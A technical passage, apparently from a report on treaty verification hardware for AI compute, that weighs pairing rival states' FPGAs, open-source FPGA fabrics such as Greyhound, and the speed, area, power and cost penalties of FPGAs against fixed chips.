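If each chip independently has a $p=10\%$ chance of being bad, the chance that at least one is sound is 99% for two chips and 99.9% for three. One sound chip keeps the key secret, even if all the others combine their shares. But any one bad chip can stop its group from signing. Extra groups do not help, because a bad chip model from one manufacturer will be in all of them. Requiring only two of the three shares would let a group sign when one chip fails to respond, but two bad chips could then recover the key.

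Myst protects its signing key, but an attacker who takes over an authorised computer can still have it sign false statements. Myst also relies on a trusted operator to choose the chips and set them up, and on a trusted developer to write their software. Two rival states have no operator or developer they both trust, so they would have to do both jobs together. Mavroudis and colleagues prove their signature scheme secure only for a fixed number of signatures, and the guarantee weakens as that number grows. A module that signs reports for years would need a scheme with a stronger proof.

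Two ordinary signatures are simpler than a joint key for signing reports, and they show which chip did not sign. A joint key is more useful for decryption, for example if the module stores sensitive data that neither state should be able to read alone. Each state could supply a smart-card chip to hold its share of the key, so that an SRAM-based FPGA would not have to store a key while the power is off.

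### Common suppliers and unequal chips

Pairing works only if no single attacker can reach both chips. Mavroudis and colleagues point out that if all the chips come from one design house, their method protects only against sabotage during fabrication. An American and a Chinese FPGA have different designers but may share suppliers. Chinese designers widely use American design software, and American vendors use Chinese packaging firms. Each state may therefore be able to reach the other's chip.

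Even a small shared risk can exceed the risk that both chips are corrupted independently. Suppose there is a 2% chance that a shared supplier has corrupted both chips, on top of an independent 10% risk for each. The chance that both are bad rises from 1% to about 3%, and adding more chips that depend on the same supplier would not bring it below 2%. Each state should therefore keep its own chip out of the other's reach, for instance by packaging it at home and using design software the other state cannot influence. That may mean accepting an older chip.

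Both chips run the same gateware by design. If it fails to hash an unusual type of packet, both FPGAs make the same mistake and their results still match. The two states could each write their own version from a shared specification, which would make identical bugs less likely but accidental mismatches more common.

The pair can run only as fast as the slower chip. A large Chinese FPGA can probably keep up with hashing at the gateway, but would struggle to keep up with a tap between servers. Where it cannot keep up, the American chip could hash everything while the Chinese chip checks a random tenth of the packet groups. If the American chip falsified 44 groups, the Chinese chip would have a 99% chance of checking at least one of them. This is a reasonable compromise for a Chinese verifier if the American chip cannot predict which groups the Chinese chip will check. A Chinese host that uses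 its own chip to stop leaks has less room to compromise, because it has to check everything the American chip sends out.

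## Could the FPGA itself be an open design?

Two states that distrust each other's FPGA vendors could use a chip whose whole design is public. Engineers have made several small FPGAs of this kind. The largest made with openly documented manufacturing processes have between 1,000 and 2,000 LUTs, which is enough to compare hashes or count packets, but not to hash traffic at network speed. A small open programmable area inside a larger fixed chip may be more useful.

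### What an open layout adds

Reviewers of a commercial FPGA can at best read the bitstream, because the vendor keeps the silicon layout secret. That layout includes the configuration logic, which could contain a hidden key or test command. If the design is open, engineers from both states can read the source of that logic and trace it down to individual transistors.

An open design would make the FPGA much easier to inspect. One-off blocks, such as the configuration logic, have no identical neighbours to compare with, so inspectors need a reference layout. An open design gives them one without the vendor's help, and reviewers can also search it for malicious functions.

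Huang points out on Bunnie Studios that a public layout does not prove what the fab made. But two governments would have the resources to destroy a sample of chips to compare them with the layout, so the layout would be more useful to them than to Huang's customers.

A chip's layout contains details from the process design kit (PDK), the files a fab gives designers for designing chips on its process, so publishing the layout usually requires the fab's permission. Three older processes have open PDKs: SkyWater's at 130 nanometres, GlobalFoundries' at 180 and one at 130 from the German research institute IHP. Moser (2025) used IHP's kit to design a chip called Greyhound, and could therefore share every file, including the final layout. These processes have large features, which limit what fits on a chip but make the chip easier to image.

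### How a generator builds an FPGA

A fabric generator is a program that turns a short description of an FPGA into the files needed to manufacture and use it. The two main open generators are OpenFPGA and FABulous. Moser's chip combines a fixed processor with a fabric from FABulous. He built the fabric in the following steps.

1. The designer fills in a table that gives the type of tile at each position. Most of Greyhound's tiles contain eight four-input LUTs, each with a flip-flop. Others contain memory, a multiplier or connections to pins.
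2. FABulous writes source code for each type of tile, including its wiring switches and configuration cells.
3. LibreLane, an open chip-design program, turns the code for each type into a layout.
4. LibreLane places copies of these layouts edge to edge, so that wires on neighbouring tiles meet.
5. FABulous lists every logic element and switch for the open place-and-route program nextpnr, and writes a table of which configuration bit controls which feature.

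To load a circuit, the user runs Yosys and nextpnr, and a short script looks up each feature in the table to write the bitstream, so nobody has to reverse-engineer the format. Greyhound's bitstream is about 15,000 bytes, or 120,000 bits, and roughly 12,500 of those bits are LUT contents.

A corrupted generator could still add a function to the fabric and leave it out of the table. Reviewers would therefore have to read the source code that FABulous generates as well as the designer's input description.

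Moser lays out each type of tile only once because laying out the whole fabric at once would take far too long. Reusing each layout also helps inspectors, since all 98 of Greyhound's LUT tiles should look the same. If the software had laid out the fabric as one mass of gates, each LUT could have a different shape.

Two states would also want to check that the layout matches the source. Moser used a program to compare the two, and wrote the final layout file with two separate tools to look for differences. He had not tested whether LibreLane produces an identical file on another computer. Until someone tests this, the states cannot assume that they could check the layout the way they can check a bitstream, by each rebuilding it and comparing hashes.

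### OpenFPGA and FABulous

OpenFPGA also has one set of tools for the chip's designer and another for its user. *Not All Fabrics Are Created Equal* (2021) reports that OpenFPGA can produce the layout of an FPGA with 160,000 LUTs in about 24 hours. OpenFPGA's maintainer, Tang (2024), says that prototyping an FPGA used to take a team of more than 100 people and now takes fewer than ten. Both figures concern design work. No chip that researchers have made with OpenFPGA on an open process comes close to 160,000 LUTs.

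The choice of layout software affects how much reviewers have to check. In *Caravel-SOFA-HD*, Tang says he used a commercial program to lay out one of the first OpenFPGA chips on SkyWater's process. *FABulous* describes a framework of the same name that works with commercial or open layout software. Moser notes that the framework's first two designs for SkyWater's shared production runs used proprietary tools and a later one used only open tools. Reviewers can check the layout a commercial tool produces, so using one does not make a chip untrustworthy. But they cannot read the tool's code to find out why something in the layout looks odd.

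The chips also load their configurations differently. Efabless' *EF_eFPGA*, a fabric made with OpenFPGA, has a configuration chain, a long row of cells through which the bits shift one place at a time. Testers can check that the chain has the right number of cells by sending in a pattern and counting the clock ticks until it emerges from an output at the far end, but a trojan that only reads the cells would pass this test.

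FABulous instead writes the cells in groups, much as a computer writes to memory, so a user can change one group and leave the rest alone. This is useful in a laboratory, but a treaty module has little need for it, and it lets an attacker change a few bits without reloading the whole file.

With an open design, the parties can remove features they don't want before manufacture. Greyhound, for example, has a block that lets the loaded circuit replace itself with any of 16 others stored on an external memory chip. Two rival states would probably leave that block out. None of the loading methods Moser describes includes a signature check, so the states would also have to add one or put their own loaders in front of the chip.

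### The chips so far

The open processes have produced mostly small test chips.

| Chip | Process | LUTs | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|
| EF_eFPGA | SkyWater, 130 nm | 384 | Passed all tests from 0 to 70 °C, according to Efabless |
| "Open-everything" FPGA | SkyWater, 130 nm | 672 | Users can program it over USB, according to its designers |
| STRIVE | SkyWater, 130 nm | 1,620 | None found |
| wafer.space FPGA | GlobalFoundries, 180 nm | 480 | Dies delivered by April 2026 |
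| Greyhound v1 | IHP, 130 nm | 784 | First tests still pending in May 2026 |
| Greyhound v2 | IHP, 130 nm | 1,024 | None found |

The 672-LUT chip is the clearest evidence that the whole approach works. *The Design Decisions behind the first Open-Everything FABulous FPGA* (2024), a 38C3 talk abstract, says that its designers used only open tools to design and program the chip. STRIVE, with 1,440 four-input and 180 five-input LUTs, is the largest chip on a list published by FABulous. A later copy of the list shows that FABulous had not yet recorded any tests of Greyhound.

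Published clock speeds are scarce. *Greyhound*, a set of slides by Moser (2026), estimates 55 megahertz for the first version and 51 for the second under typical conditions. For a hot chip with a low supply voltage, the estimate for the first version drops to 34 megahertz. These are software estimates for the fixed processor, not measurements of the programmable fabric.

Both designs are large for the little logic they provide. EF_eFPGA takes up 6.7 square millimetres, and Greyhound's whole die, including its processor and memory, takes up 18.

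New designs can also contain ordinary mistakes. Moser found a fault in simulation that reversed the signal for switching on an output pin. He simulated the fabric's source code but could not get a simulation of its individual gates to work. A commercial FPGA has the advantage that thousands of customers have already used it.

### Shared production runs

Small projects rely on shared runs, in which many designers split the cost of one set of masks. Moser's slides list three current programmes.

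| Programme | Process | Price | What the designer receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChipFoundry | SkyWater, 130 nm | $14,950 for up to 15 mm² | 100 packaged chips |
| wafer.space | GlobalFoundries, 180 nm | $8,500 for about 20 mm² | 1,000 dies mounted on boards |
| IHP | IHP, 130 nm | €1,500 or €2,800 per mm² | Not specified |

A die costs $8.50 at wafer.space. A chip of Greyhound's size would cost €27,000 to €50,000 at IHP, and a government could easily afford either.

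These programmes are cheap but not always dependable. The deadline for submitting designs to wafer.space's first run was 3 December 2025 (Ansell, *wafer.space GF180MCU Run 1*). By April 2026, Moser's 480-LUT FPGA from that run had arrived and registration for a second run was open (Moser, posting as mole99, *wafer.space bare dies and CoB have arrived!*). But Moser also reports that another shared run was cancelled in autumn 2025, and that a chip with designs from a summer school had to wait for a later run at IHP. Treaty parties that needed replacement modules for 15 years would have to pay for their own production or make all the spares at the start.

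### What fits in a thousand LUTs?

A circuit that compares two hashes fits easily if they arrive one bit at a time, because it needs fewer than 20 LUTs. A four-input LUT can take one bit from each hash, the result so far and a reset signal. A flip-flop stores the new result, and a small counter marks the end of the hash.

Storing the hashes is harder. One of Efabless's example circuits, a 160-bit memory, uses 41 of the 64 logic blocks on its chip. At that rate, a single 256-bit hash would need about 66 blocks and would not fit. Greyhound avoids this problem with seven separate four-kilobyte memory blocks, but those are fixed circuits that a fab can target.

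A hash engine for a fast network link does not fit on even the larger Greyhound. The SHA-3 circuit that Cankaya and colleagues considered takes about 5,500 six-input LUTs. That is over five times as many LUTs as the larger Greyhound has, and Greyhound's LUTs have only four inputs. Greyhound also has no fast network transceivers.

Nobody appears to have published the size of a hash or signature circuit on one of these open fabrics. The best guide is a tiny processor, which could hash and sign in software. Moser separately fitted two such processors on the first Greyhound, using 720 and 754 of its 784 logic cells.

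The second processor handles one bit at a time, so a 32-bit operation takes at least 32 clock cycles. At 50 megahertz, it could perform at most about 1.6 million such operations per second. If hashing takes 50 operations per byte, the processor can hash about 31 kilobytes per second, which is more than a million times too slow for the worst-case gateway. If a signature takes 50 million operations, the processor needs about half a minute to produce one.

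| Job | Does it fit? |
|---|---|
| Comparing two hashes | Yes, easily |
| Counting packets or operations | Yes |
| Signing one report an hour | Probably, if the software fits in memory |
| Checking a 10-megabyte bitstream in a loader | Yes, but it would take over five minutes at each power-up |
| Hashing a fast network link | No |

The signing key would also have to survive a power cut. Efabless' *Ophelia eFPGA GFMPW1 rerun* describes a 112-LUT FPGA with about 9,000 electronic fuses to store its configuration. Similar fuses could hold a key, but the host could locate them from a public layout. Storing the key on a separate smart-card chip supplied by the verifier may be safer.

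A small fabric could carry out a long calculation in stages by loading a new circuit for each one. In simulation, Greyhound takes about five milliseconds to load a circuit from external memory. Both states would have to review every stage and accept a chip that can reconfigure itself.

### Does the fab now know too much?

A fab receives the full layout of any chip it makes, so an open FPGA design mostly saves it the work of reverse engineering the fabric and the purpose of each configuration cell. The fab still does not know which circuit the parties will load or where the toolchain will place the critical logic.

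That uncertainty protects a small fabric much less than a large one. In the earlier example of 10 sabotaged LUTs and 50 critical ones, the chance of a hit was about 0.5% on an FPGA with 100,000 LUTs. On Greyhound's 784, it is

$$1-\left(1-\frac{50}{784}\right)^{10}\approx 48\%$$

A design that fills 96% of the fabric also leaves the toolchain little room to move anything. The parties can spread a small circuit across different locations, but they cannot hide it among thousands of unused LUTs.

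An open treaty chip would also lack the ordinary customers on whom Trimberger's argument partly relies. If only treaty modules use the chip, the fab knows that every wafer is meant for them. The two governments could sell the same chip to universities and companies, but probably not in numbers comparable to those of commercial FPGAs.

The parties would therefore have to rely more on inspection, which Greyhound's small size makes easier. Each of its LUT tiles is about 0.23 by 0.24 millimetres. A laboratory could image a whole die and compare it with the published layout, including the configuration logic. This tradeoff would be worthwhile for two states with their own laboratories, but not for anyone who has to rely on the fab's assurances.

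### A small fabric inside a fixed chip

An embedded FPGA is a programmable area within an ASIC. *Embedded FPGA Developments in 130nm and 28nm CMOS for Machine Learning* (Gonski, 2024) describes two for processing data from particle detectors. The FABulous generator produced both designs, and tests of the manufactured chips verified them. The 28-nanometre version shows that the generator also works on newer processes, although the PDKs for those processes are usually secret.

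Chip designers have also studied using embedded FPGAs to hide part of a design from the fab, a technique called redaction. They move the sensitive logic into the programmable area and load it after manufacture. *Exploring eFPGA-based Redaction for IP Protection* (2021) considers redaction as a defence against copying, but it would also stop a fab from seeing the sensitive part of a treaty circuit.

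In a treaty chip, the fixed part could contain the network transceivers, memory and hash engines. The programmable part could choose which packets to sample, compare hashes and apply the rules. This division makes sense because the host can recompute every hash from its stored data, so sabotage in the hash engines would be easier to expose than sabotage in the logic that applies the rules.

The fab would still know which wires connect the two parts, so the programmable area should send a changing code, as Wu and colleagues' protected alarm does, instead of reporting a match on a single wire. The configuration logic would also remain fixed, so inspectors would have to examine it closely.

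Companies already sell embedded FPGAs large enough for this. Zero ASIC's *Platypus Embedded FPGAs* lists one with 2,048 LUTs in about one square millimetre and another, released in June 2026, with 51,840 LUTs in 23 square millimetres. GlobalFoundries makes both on 12-nanometre processes. In November 2025, QuickLogic announced that the chip designer Chipus had chosen its embedded FPGA for a data-centre chip, according to Semicon Leaders Asia's *QuickLogic eFPGA Hard IP Selected by Chipus* (2025).

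Zero ASIC publishes the architecture, bitstream format and software of its FPGAs, but does not list the silicon layout among the open parts. Two governments could ask for private access to the layout. Access would give them a much larger fabric than any on the open processes, though on chips that are harder to image.

An open architecture would also make it easier to replace or pair chips. If one fab stopped production, another could make a chip that accepts the same reviewed bitstream. An American and a Chinese fab could each make a version, and both chips in a pair would load the same bitstream. The two layouts would differ, and each state would need to inspect its own, but both chips would have any flaw in the shared architecture.

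## What does an FPGA cost in speed, area and power compared with a fixed chip?

A circuit built from LUTs takes up roughly 35 times as much silicon as the same circuit in a fixed chip made on a comparable process. It also runs three to five times slower and uses about 14 times as much switching power. These overheads are easily acceptable in a gateway at the edge of a data centre or in a module that signs reports. They become expensive when every accelerator needs its own module.

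### Where the penalty comes from

The two-bit match check shows why an FPGA needs more area. A fixed chip needs about ten transistors for the check. A six-input LUT has 64 memory cells of about six transistors each, so the cells alone take about 384 transistors, even if the circuit uses only two of the inputs. The LUT also needs a selector to read the right cell, and switches with their own memory cells to connect it to the rest of the circuit.

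Most of the extra area is in those connections. Kuon and Rose (2007), in *Measuring the Gap Between FPGAs and ASICs*, modelled an FPGA similar to Xilinx's Virtex-E and calculated that the LUTs and flip-flops took up 3.4% of the area of a logic cluster and its neighbouring wiring. A fixed chip needs about the same area for the logic but almost none of the rest, which suggests that an FPGA needs about 29 times as much area (100/3.4).

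The switches also slow signals down. In each tick of the clock, a signal has to leave one flip-flop, pass through the logic and the wiring, and settle at the next flip-flop before that one stores it. The clock period $T$ must therefore satisfy

$$T \ge t_{\text{leave}} + t_{\text{logic}} + t_{\text{wiring}} + t_{\text{settle}}$$

*Pipeline-Stage—Resolved Timing Characterization of FPGA and ASIC Implementations of a RISC-V Processor* (Darvishi, 2025) reports that wiring delay in realistic FPGA designs is often two to five times the logic delay. If the logic takes 1 nanosecond, the wiring adds 2 to 5 nanoseconds, which limits the clock to between 333 and 167 megahertz before counting the delay of the flip-flops. Designers of a fixed chip can choose the width, spacing and layer of each wire, and use stronger gates on slow paths, to reduce delay.

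The extra wires and switches also increase dynamic power, the power used to charge and discharge the circuit whenever a signal changes. Idle transistors also leak a little current, so a larger chip tends to have higher static power, which it draws even when nothing is switching.

### The gap in 2007

Kuon and Rose implemented the same circuits on an Altera Stratix II FPGA and as standard-cell ASIC designs, both on 90-nanometre processes. They rejected any circuit whose flip-flop counts from the two toolchains differed by more than 5%, because the tools might have built different designs. The table gives the average FPGA-to-ASIC ratios.

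| What the circuit uses | Area | Delay, fastest FPGAs | Delay, slowest FPGAs | Dynamic power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LUTs and flip-flops only | 35 | 3.4 | 4.6 | 14 |
| Also hard multipliers | 25 | 3.5 | 4.6 | 12 |
| Also hard memories | 33 | 3.5 | 4.8 | 14 |
| Both | 18 | 3.0 | 4.1 | 7.1 |

The table has two delay columns because vendors test finished FPGAs and sell the faster ones separately. Makers of fixed chips usually design for the worst case, so Kuon and Rose consider the slowest FPGAs the fairer comparison.

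Individual circuits varied widely around the averages, with area ratios from 17 to 54 for those built only from LUTs and flip-flops. The measurements exclude input and output circuits, which are hard blocks on an FPGA and so should have a smaller penalty. Kuon and Rose could not draw a useful conclusion about static power, because the ratio was 87 under typical conditions and 5.4 under worst-case conditions.

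For a job that must keep up with a network link, the area and speed penalties multiply. An FPGA that runs 3.4 times slower than a fixed chip needs 3.4 times as many copies of the circuit, and each copy takes 35 times the area, so the same throughput takes about 119 times as much silicon. The price of the chip does not rise by the same factor, because an FPGA vendor spreads its design costs over many customers.

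### What hard blocks have changed

Hard blocks reduce the area gap much more than the speed gap. Kuon and Rose estimated that a design using every hard block on a Stratix II would need only about 4.7 times the area of a fixed chip. They found that hard multipliers sometimes slowed a circuit because signals had to travel further to reach them.

*Measuring the Gap Between FPGAs and ASICs* predates the much larger hard blocks on modern FPGAs. *You Cannot Improve What You Do not Measure* (2018) compares FPGA and ASIC versions of three architectures for running image-recognition networks, which rely on multipliers and memory. The FPGA versions took 8.7 times the area on average and were 2.8 to 6.3 times slower. The part that does most of the arithmetic made up as much as 60% of the total area and was 13 to 31 times larger than in the ASICs.

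Hard blocks therefore make FPGAs smaller, but they also reduce the benefit of configuring the chip after fabrication. If treaty designers avoid them for critical logic, the area gap would be closer to 35 times than to 8.7 times.

Random placement can also reduce speed. Kuon and Rose ran the FPGA toolchain with five seeds for each circuit and kept the fastest result. Two states could do the same if they generated all five seeds jointly. But if every module has its own placement, the clock must be slow enough for the slowest module, or the parties must discard placements that miss the target speed. Darvishi considers this variation a basic difference from fixed chips, whose timing varies less and more predictably.

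The gap also depends on which manufacturing processes the parties would use. Commercial FPGAs mostly use 16 to 28-nanometre processes, while a fixed chip that both states could easily image might use a 130-nanometre one. *Wildcat* (2025) describes small educational processors built both on commercial FPGAs and with SkyWater's open 130-nanometre kit, with clock targets of 200 megahertz for the FPGAs and 50 megahertz for the fixed chip. These targets are settings given to the design tools, and the FPGA target was deliberately ambitious, but they show that a fixed chip on an old process is not necessarily faster than a modern FPGA.

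### How much an engine can do per clock tick

Public standards define the functions that a module needs, so one can estimate how many circuits a given speed requires. A hash function or cipher processes data in blocks and puts each block through a fixed number of rounds.

SHA-256, the most widely used version of SHA-2, takes 64 rounds to process a 512-bit block, so a circuit that does one round per clock cycle processes 8 bits per cycle. At the same rate, SHA3-256 takes 24 rounds for 1,088 bits, or about 45 bits per cycle. AES-256 takes 14 rounds for 128 bits, but in counter mode, which AES-GCM uses, each block can be processed independently. Designers can therefore build all 14 rounds as a pipeline that finishes one 128-bit block per cycle.

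An FPGA's realistic clock speed depends on what else it does. In *SPAC*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) generated network switches for a recent AMD accelerator card. A core that only reads packet headers and forwards packets reached 350 megahertz and took 4,470 LUTs. Complete switches with buffers and scheduling reached 137 to 165 megahertz, and the largest took 315,600 LUTs. These figures come from the toolchain after placement and routing.

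Below is the number of engines needed at 800 gigabits per second, the rate of a current high-end network card such as Nvidia's ConnectX-8.

| Function | Bits per tick | Engines at 150 MHz | Engines at 350 MHz |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHA-256 | 8 | 667 | 286 |
| SHA3-256 | 45 | 118 | 51 |
| AES-256 in counter mode | 128 | 42 | 18 |

SHA-2 is a poor choice for this job. The AES row covers only encryption, and AES-GCM also needs a circuit that computes an authentication code for each message. The parallel AES engines must never use the same counter value twice with the same key. Petrie and Aarne warn that even one repetition could let an attacker work out the key. Designers can prevent this by giving each engine its own range of counter values.

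### Hashing 800 gigabits per second

A module needs fewer copies of a faster hash circuit. The SHA-3 circuit on which Cankaya and colleagues base their gateway estimate handles 34 gigabits per second, five times as much as the table's simple engine handles at 150 megahertz. A module would need 24 copies to handle 800 gigabits per second, which would take 132,000 LUTs, or about 26% of the $4,000 FPGA in that estimate. If the surrounding logic forced them to run at half speed, the module would need 48 copies and 52% of the chip. Duplicating every copy to detect trojans would then fill the chip.

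A link at the edge of a data centre needs only three copies at 100 gigabits per second, which Cankaya and colleagues give as a typical speed.

All of these copies have to receive data at the right rate. At 150 megahertz, 800 gigabits per second is more than 5,300 bits per tick. The complete Ethernet switches that Li and colleagues built move 512 bits at a time, so a module would need about 11 such paths side by side. It would also have to divide the packets between the hash engines. A single hash cannot be split between engines, because each block depends on the result of the previous one. With 24 engines, the module could send every 24th packet to the same engine, and each engine would build its own hash while the packets arrive.

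A passive tap needs much less logic than a switch because it does not decide where packets go. In Li and colleagues' Ethernet switch, doubling the ports from 8 to 16 almost quadrupled the LUTs, from 80,100 to 315,600. Keeping the verification module as a tap that only reads traffic therefore saves more logic than a faster hash circuit would.

Delay is a smaller problem. Li and colleagues calculate that a packet crosses their bare core in 34 nanoseconds and the 16-port Ethernet switch in 109. A tap on a split fibre adds no delay, because the original packet does not wait for the hash. A module that encrypts traffic is on the packet's path, but in counter mode it can do most of the AES work before the packet arrives, because the cipher produces a stream of bits that does not depend on the data. The module then only has to combine that stream with the packet's data.

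### What encryption would cost in power

Petrie and Aarne estimate how much computation encryption takes by counting operations. AES-256 applies about four operations to each byte in each of its 14 rounds, a total they round down to 50 per byte, and authentication adds another 25. At 75 operations per byte, encrypting 800 gigabits per second takes 7.5 trillion operations per second, or about 0.4% of what an H100 can do. They use the same percentage as a rough estimate of encryption's share of the accelerator's power.

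We can apply the 2007 FPGA penalty to these shares. In the table, 7.1 is the penalty for circuits that use both hard multipliers and hard memories, and 14 is the penalty for circuits made only of LUTs and flip-flops.

| Data path | Petrie and Aarne's method | With 7.1 times the power | With 14 times the power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network card, 100 GB/s | 0.4% | 3% | 5% |
| NVLink, 900 GB/s | 3% | 24% | 48% |
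| Accelerator's memory, 3,000 GB/s | 11% | 81% | 159% |

An H100 draws up to about 700 watts, so encryption at the network card would take about 3 watts in fixed logic and 19 to 37 watts on an FPGA. These figures are very rough because an operation on an H100 may use more or less energy than the same operation in a dedicated AES circuit, and the 2007 ratios may not hold for modern chips. They also leave out static power and the transceivers.

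The differences between the rows are larger than these uncertainties. An FPGA is plausible at the network card, but on the path to the accelerator's memory it could use more power than the accelerator itself, and the server would have to remove the extra heat.

The module could reduce the load by checking only part of the traffic. Petrie and Aarne suggest pseudo-random authenticity checks for an Interlock that cannot encrypt everything. The checks would make forging data risky, but they would not keep the data secret.

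### Signing a few reports a minute

The penalty hardly matters for signatures. By a rough count, an elliptic-curve signature takes 4,000 multiplications of 256-bit numbers. A small circuit made of LUTs can process one bit of such a multiplication per clock cycle, so the whole signature takes about a million cycles.

A future quantum computer could forge elliptic-curve signatures, so a long treaty would need another method. One option is SLH-DSA, a hash-based signature scheme that NIST standardised in 2024. Its most compact version at the lowest security level takes about two million short hashes per signature, or about 50 million clock ticks on the simple SHA-3 engine.

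| Signature | Clock ticks | FPGA at 150 MHz | Fixed chip, 3.4 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elliptic curve | 1 million | 7 milliseconds | 2 milliseconds |
| SLH-DSA | 50 million | 0.33 seconds | 0.10 seconds |

If the module signs three reports a minute, even the slower signature keeps the circuit busy less than 2% of the time. SLH-DSA also suits an FPGA because it can use the module's existing hash engine and needs no hard multipliers.

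For jobs like this, the parties can choose between an FPGA and a fixed chip on grounds other than speed. The same gateware may work on both. For example, OpenTitan is an open-source design for a root of trust, the component that holds a device's keys and checks its software. Engineers run it on FPGA boards during development, and manufacturers also make it as a fixed chip.

### Rechecking part of an accelerator's work

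FPGAs do worst at arithmetic. Petrie and Aarne would like the Guarantee Processor to recheck the work of one of the 192 processing units on a Blackwell chip. If a programmable copy of that unit takes 13 to 31 times the area of the original, as the arithmetic circuits in *You Cannot Improve What You Do not Measure* did, it would need an area equal to 7% to 16% of the whole Blackwell chip.

That copy would also be 2.8 to 6.3 times slower, and adding enough copies to make up the difference would bring the total to between 19% of the Blackwell chip's area and all of it. This calculation assumes that the FPGA uses the same process as the accelerator and that the ratios for image-recognition circuits carry over. Even 19% would be a large and expensive addition to every accelerator.

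### The FlexHEG cost budget

Petrie and Aarne say that verification hardware should not burden AI developers significantly. Their "rough guess" is that an acceptable increase in cost would be 1% to 2% in ordinary use, 5% if regulation requires it and 20% if there is high-level support.

Suppose a data centre costs $40,000 per accelerator, including its share of the servers, network and building. A cluster with 100,000 accelerators then costs $4 billion. The table shows how much $4,000 FPGAs would add to that cost, excluding the boards, enclosures and installation.

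| Where the FPGAs are | Number | Cost | Share of the cluster's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway, with spares | 10 | $40,000 | 0.001% |
| One for every eight accelerators | 12,500 | $50 million | 1.25% |
| One for every accelerator | 100,000 | $400 million | 10% |

The gateway is so cheap that its FPGAs could cost a hundred times as much without affecting the budget. One FPGA per eight accelerators just about fits the budget for ordinary use, if it can handle their combined traffic. One FPGA per accelerator would be acceptable only with high-level support.

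Pairing an American FPGA with a Chinese one doubles these costs. If eight accelerators shared a pair, the FPGAs would cost $8,000, or 2.5% of the accelerators' cost, a level that requires regulation. If every accelerator had its own pair, the FPGAs alone would reach the 20% limit.

### When a fixed chip becomes cheaper

A fixed chip (ASIC) is expensive to develop but cheap to copy. EEJournal notes that an FPGA buyer pays the foundry no development charge, and that FPGA design tools may cost a thousandth as much as ASIC tools. But the buyer pays for logic that the design cannot use, often 10% or more of the chip, because a full FPGA is hard to route.

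If a fixed chip costs $D$ more to develop, and one FPGA costs $F$ and one fixed chip $A$, the fixed chip becomes cheaper at a volume of

$$N = \frac{D}{F-A}$$

If the parties replaced the $4,000 FPGA with a fixed chip that costs $200 to make, the break-even volume would depend mainly on how advanced the manufacturing process is, because newer processes need more expensive masks and more design work.

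| Extra development cost | Break-even volume |
|---|---|
| $5 million | about 1,300 |
| $20 million | about 5,300 |
| $100 million | about 26,000 |

A programme with 10,000 modules would therefore save money with a fixed chip if the extra development cost were $20 million, but not if it were $100 million. At one module per accelerator, a single cluster of 100,000 accelerators would justify even the most expensive chip in the table, while a few dozen gateways would be too few to justify any of them.

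The result is different for a small module that only compares hashes or signs reports. If the FPGA costs $50 and the fixed chip $5, the parties would have to build about 111,000 modules to recover $5 million in development costs for the fixed chip. A shared production run on an old process lowers the foundry's charge to thousands of dollars, but the parties would still have to pay engineers to design and check the chip.

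These figures assume that the fixed chip never needs to change. If the parties find a serious flaw after installation, spend another $10 million on a corrected version and replace every chip, the break-even volume for the $20 million chip rises from 5,300 to about 8,300. They also have to wait for the new chips, whereas they could load a corrected bitstream into an FPGA as soon as both sides had signed it.

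FPGAs are also normally quicker to obtain than a new fixed chip, which must first go through design, mask-making, fabrication and testing. According to EEJournal, distributors can deliver some FPGA models the next day, although buyers in China reportedly faced waits of about a year for imported parts in 2026. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding verification logic to the leading accelerator designs would take one to four years, and that older accelerators would remain useful for frontier AI for another 2.7 to 3.9 years.

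The parties could start with FPGAs and move the heaviest jobs to fixed circuits once the rules have settled. They could also keep a small programmable area inside the fixed chip. If programmable logic takes 35 times the area of fixed logic, moving 2% of a chip's logic into programmable fabric increases the total logic area by about 70%, and moving 10% makes it 4.4 times as large. Designers would therefore have to limit the programmable part to the decisions that most need protection from the fab.
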